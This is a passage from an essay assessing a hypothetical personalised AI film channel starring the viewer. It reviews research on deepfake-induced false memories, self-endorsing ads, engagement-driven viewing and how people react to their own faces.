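However, the pictures didn't show the participants themselves. The researchers tested their memories only minutes after showing them two similar sets of pictures, so some people may just have forgotten which set contained the military vehicle. That is a much smaller mistake than remembering a day out that never happened. The experiment also didn't test how long the false memories lasted.

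Video may not be especially good at creating false memories. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes, some of which didn't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. People also saw clips of some of the remakes, and the clips of the fake ones were deepfakes. On average, 49 percent of people had a false memory of a fake remake, but the deepfake didn't work significantly better than a short written description for any of the four fake remakes.

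The 49 percent is less alarming than it looks because it includes people who said they had only heard of the remake, which somebody might say after vaguely recalling an internet rumor. But the researchers used the same definition for text and video, so comparing the two is still useful.

Murphy and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which 80 percent of people who read an account of a childhood balloon ride came to "remember" it, compared with 50 percent of those who saw a doctored photo of themselves in the balloon. One explanation is that people imagine the scene as they read and later mistake what they imagined for a memory, while a photo leaves them less to imagine.

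In another experiment they cite, people who saw a doctored video of themselves cheating at a task became more likely to believe they had cheated. This experiment comes closest to a film starring the viewer, but those people had reason to think the video was real, while John would know that My Channel had made up his bank robbery. The risk is greater with ordinary scenes. If the server used his family photos to put him and his sister at the seaside one Christmas, he might eventually be unsure whether they had gone.

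### Liking what your avatar sells

Advertisers have a more obvious use for John's face, which is to show him endorsing their products. Ahn and Bailenson (2011) compared advertisements showing participants themselves with advertisements showing a stranger. In online advertisements, people liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy it when they saw themselves endorsing it. In virtual reality, they preferred the clothing brand their own avatar wore.

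Bailenson writes that the trick worked even though people could easily see that their heads were pasted onto the figures in the advertisements. He adds that LinkedIn had begun to put applicants' own photos in job advertisements.

*Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement*, a later paper reporting two experiments, suggests that a face alone may not be enough. In the first experiment, with 63 people, advertisements for unfamiliar brands worked better with both the viewer's name and picture than with only the picture or neither. This is somewhat at odds with Ahn and Bailenson's finding that photos were more persuasive than text. Perhaps people had become used to seeing their faces on screens by the time of the later experiment.

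These experiments measured liking and intentions rather than purchases. The brands in Ahn and Bailenson's photo experiment were fictitious, so nobody had an opinion of them beforehand. John has probably had decades to form an opinion of Coca-Cola, so a picture of himself holding a can would presumably change it less than it would his opinion of a new brand.

The system in Google's application would reportedly insert finished advertisements into John's films without casting him in them. But a carmaker might gladly pay to include him if it thought that seeing himself drive its new car would make him much more likely to visit a showroom. At current prices, a five-second shot of this would cost about 40 cents to generate. John would then need to agree to appear in advertisements as well as in films.

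### Watching longer than you want to

Advertising would tempt Google to treat viewing time as a measure of how much John likes his films, although the sample prompt doesn't use viewing time. Research on other media suggests that what holds people's attention only partly overlaps with what they say they value.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They asked about 800 users which tweets they wanted to see, comparing tweets picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with the latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political tweets, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

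So Twitter's algorithm did a tolerable job except where anger drew people in. It also uses signals such as likes and replies, which take some effort, while viewing time goes up even if John has fallen asleep. A romantic comedy has no political opponents to be angry at, but it can end every episode on a cliffhanger, and John might stay up late watching and regret it the next day.

People often know that they watch too much. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them a tool for setting their own daily limits. Those people cut their use of Facebook, YouTube and several other popular apps by about 16 percent, although setting a limit was optional. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that problems with self-control cause 31 percent of social media use. If the same share applied to My Channel,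 John would wish he had skipped nearly 19 minutes of every hour he watched.

Viewing history has a related problem. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman analyzed the records of an Australian company that rented out DVDs by mail. Customers tended to keep worthy films, such as documentaries, longer than entertaining ones, apparently because they kept putting off watching them. A prompt based on John's most-watched titles would reflect what he chooses when he is tired and miss the documentary he has been meaning to watch.

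None of these experiments involved generated video, so their findings may not apply to it. But Google could learn a good deal by asking John the next morning whether he was glad he had watched his film, much as YouTube already surveys its viewers.

### Why would anyone want to watch themselves?

Heer asks, "Why does Google think I would want to watch myself?" Fike finds it bad enough to hear her own voice on a recording, and many people dislike hearing theirs too. We hear our own voices partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording sounds thin and unfamiliar even when it is accurate.

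Mita, Dermer and Knight (1977) showed people two photos of themselves, one normal and one reversed as in a mirror. People tended to prefer the mirror image, which they saw every day, while their friends tended to prefer the normal one. An accurate avatar might therefore look slightly wrong to John but right to his family. Google could reverse his face, but then it might look wrong to his family.

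Albrecht and colleagues also cite research in which people found AI avatars with their own faces more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces. If the same is true of films, improving the video model may not help until it is very good, because viewers know their own faces so well.

On the other hand, people like a flattering picture. Epley and Whitchurch (2008), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, blended people's photos with more and less attractive faces and asked them to pick out the real one. People tended to choose a version better looking than they were. My Channel could make John a little more handsome, and he might think the likeness was accurate.

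*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, includes an experiment by Wu, Ma and Zhang (2021) with the face-swapping app Zao. They measured how people felt about their looks after watching a deepfake and reported a "self-enhancement effect". One plausible answer to Heer, then, is that people might enjoy watching an improved version of themselves.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people enjoy seeing themselves on screen. OpenAI's testers liked putting themselves into Sora videos, although most people who downloaded the app soon stopped using it. Murphy and colleagues mention an exhibition at the International Center of Photography in New York that used deepfakes to insert visitors into scenes from the film *The Warriors*. Visitors might enjoy seeing themselves in a film once without wanting to do so regularly.

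People can also like the idea of a digital copy without benefiting from it. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested mental health chatbots that imitated their users. Several participants said they would like to use such a chatbot in future, and one wanted to use it every day. But the apparent gains in motivation and acceptance weren't statistically significant.

Survey results are mostly discouraging for Google, though no available survey covers a channel like this. Murphy and colleagues asked people whether they would like technology that let them choose the actors in a film. About 31 percent answered definitely or probably yes, 55 percent answered definitely or probably no, and the rest were unsure. The researchers asked this just after revealing that they had fooled people with fake films, which probably made the answers more negative. The participants also don't represent the general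 public, because their average age was 25 and students had recruited them for a class project.

Some respondents worried that people couldn't discuss a film if everyone saw a different version. Others objected to constant choice, and one wrote, "I like movies to escape. Not to select variables." My Channel would make those choices for its viewers, which might satisfy that person, but someone who watches films to escape may not want to see themselves on screen.

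The most recent figures come from a survey by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup. Fike cites it as a sign that demand is weak. The survey found that 49 percent of Americans had a negative view of companies that use AI-generated advertising. Majorities in each political party also disapproved of AI-created people or voices in advertisements, even when the company disclosed them. Fike's article doesn't include the sample size or the wording of the questions.

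The survey is weak evidence about My Channel because it concerns advertisements, which people often dislike regardless of how they're made. Someone who disapproves of AI actors in commercials might also still enjoy a free comedy about themselves. The result would be more relevant if Google put John into the commercials, since he would then be the AI-created person.

Google could measure demand much better by swapping faces in an existing series, which should cost far less than making new films. It could show the series to volunteers for at least a month, since the effect of He and colleagues' clips changed after two weeks. Half would see their own face on the lead, and half a stranger's. Because both groups would get the same plot, Google could see how much the viewer's own face affected how long people watched and whether they were glad they had.
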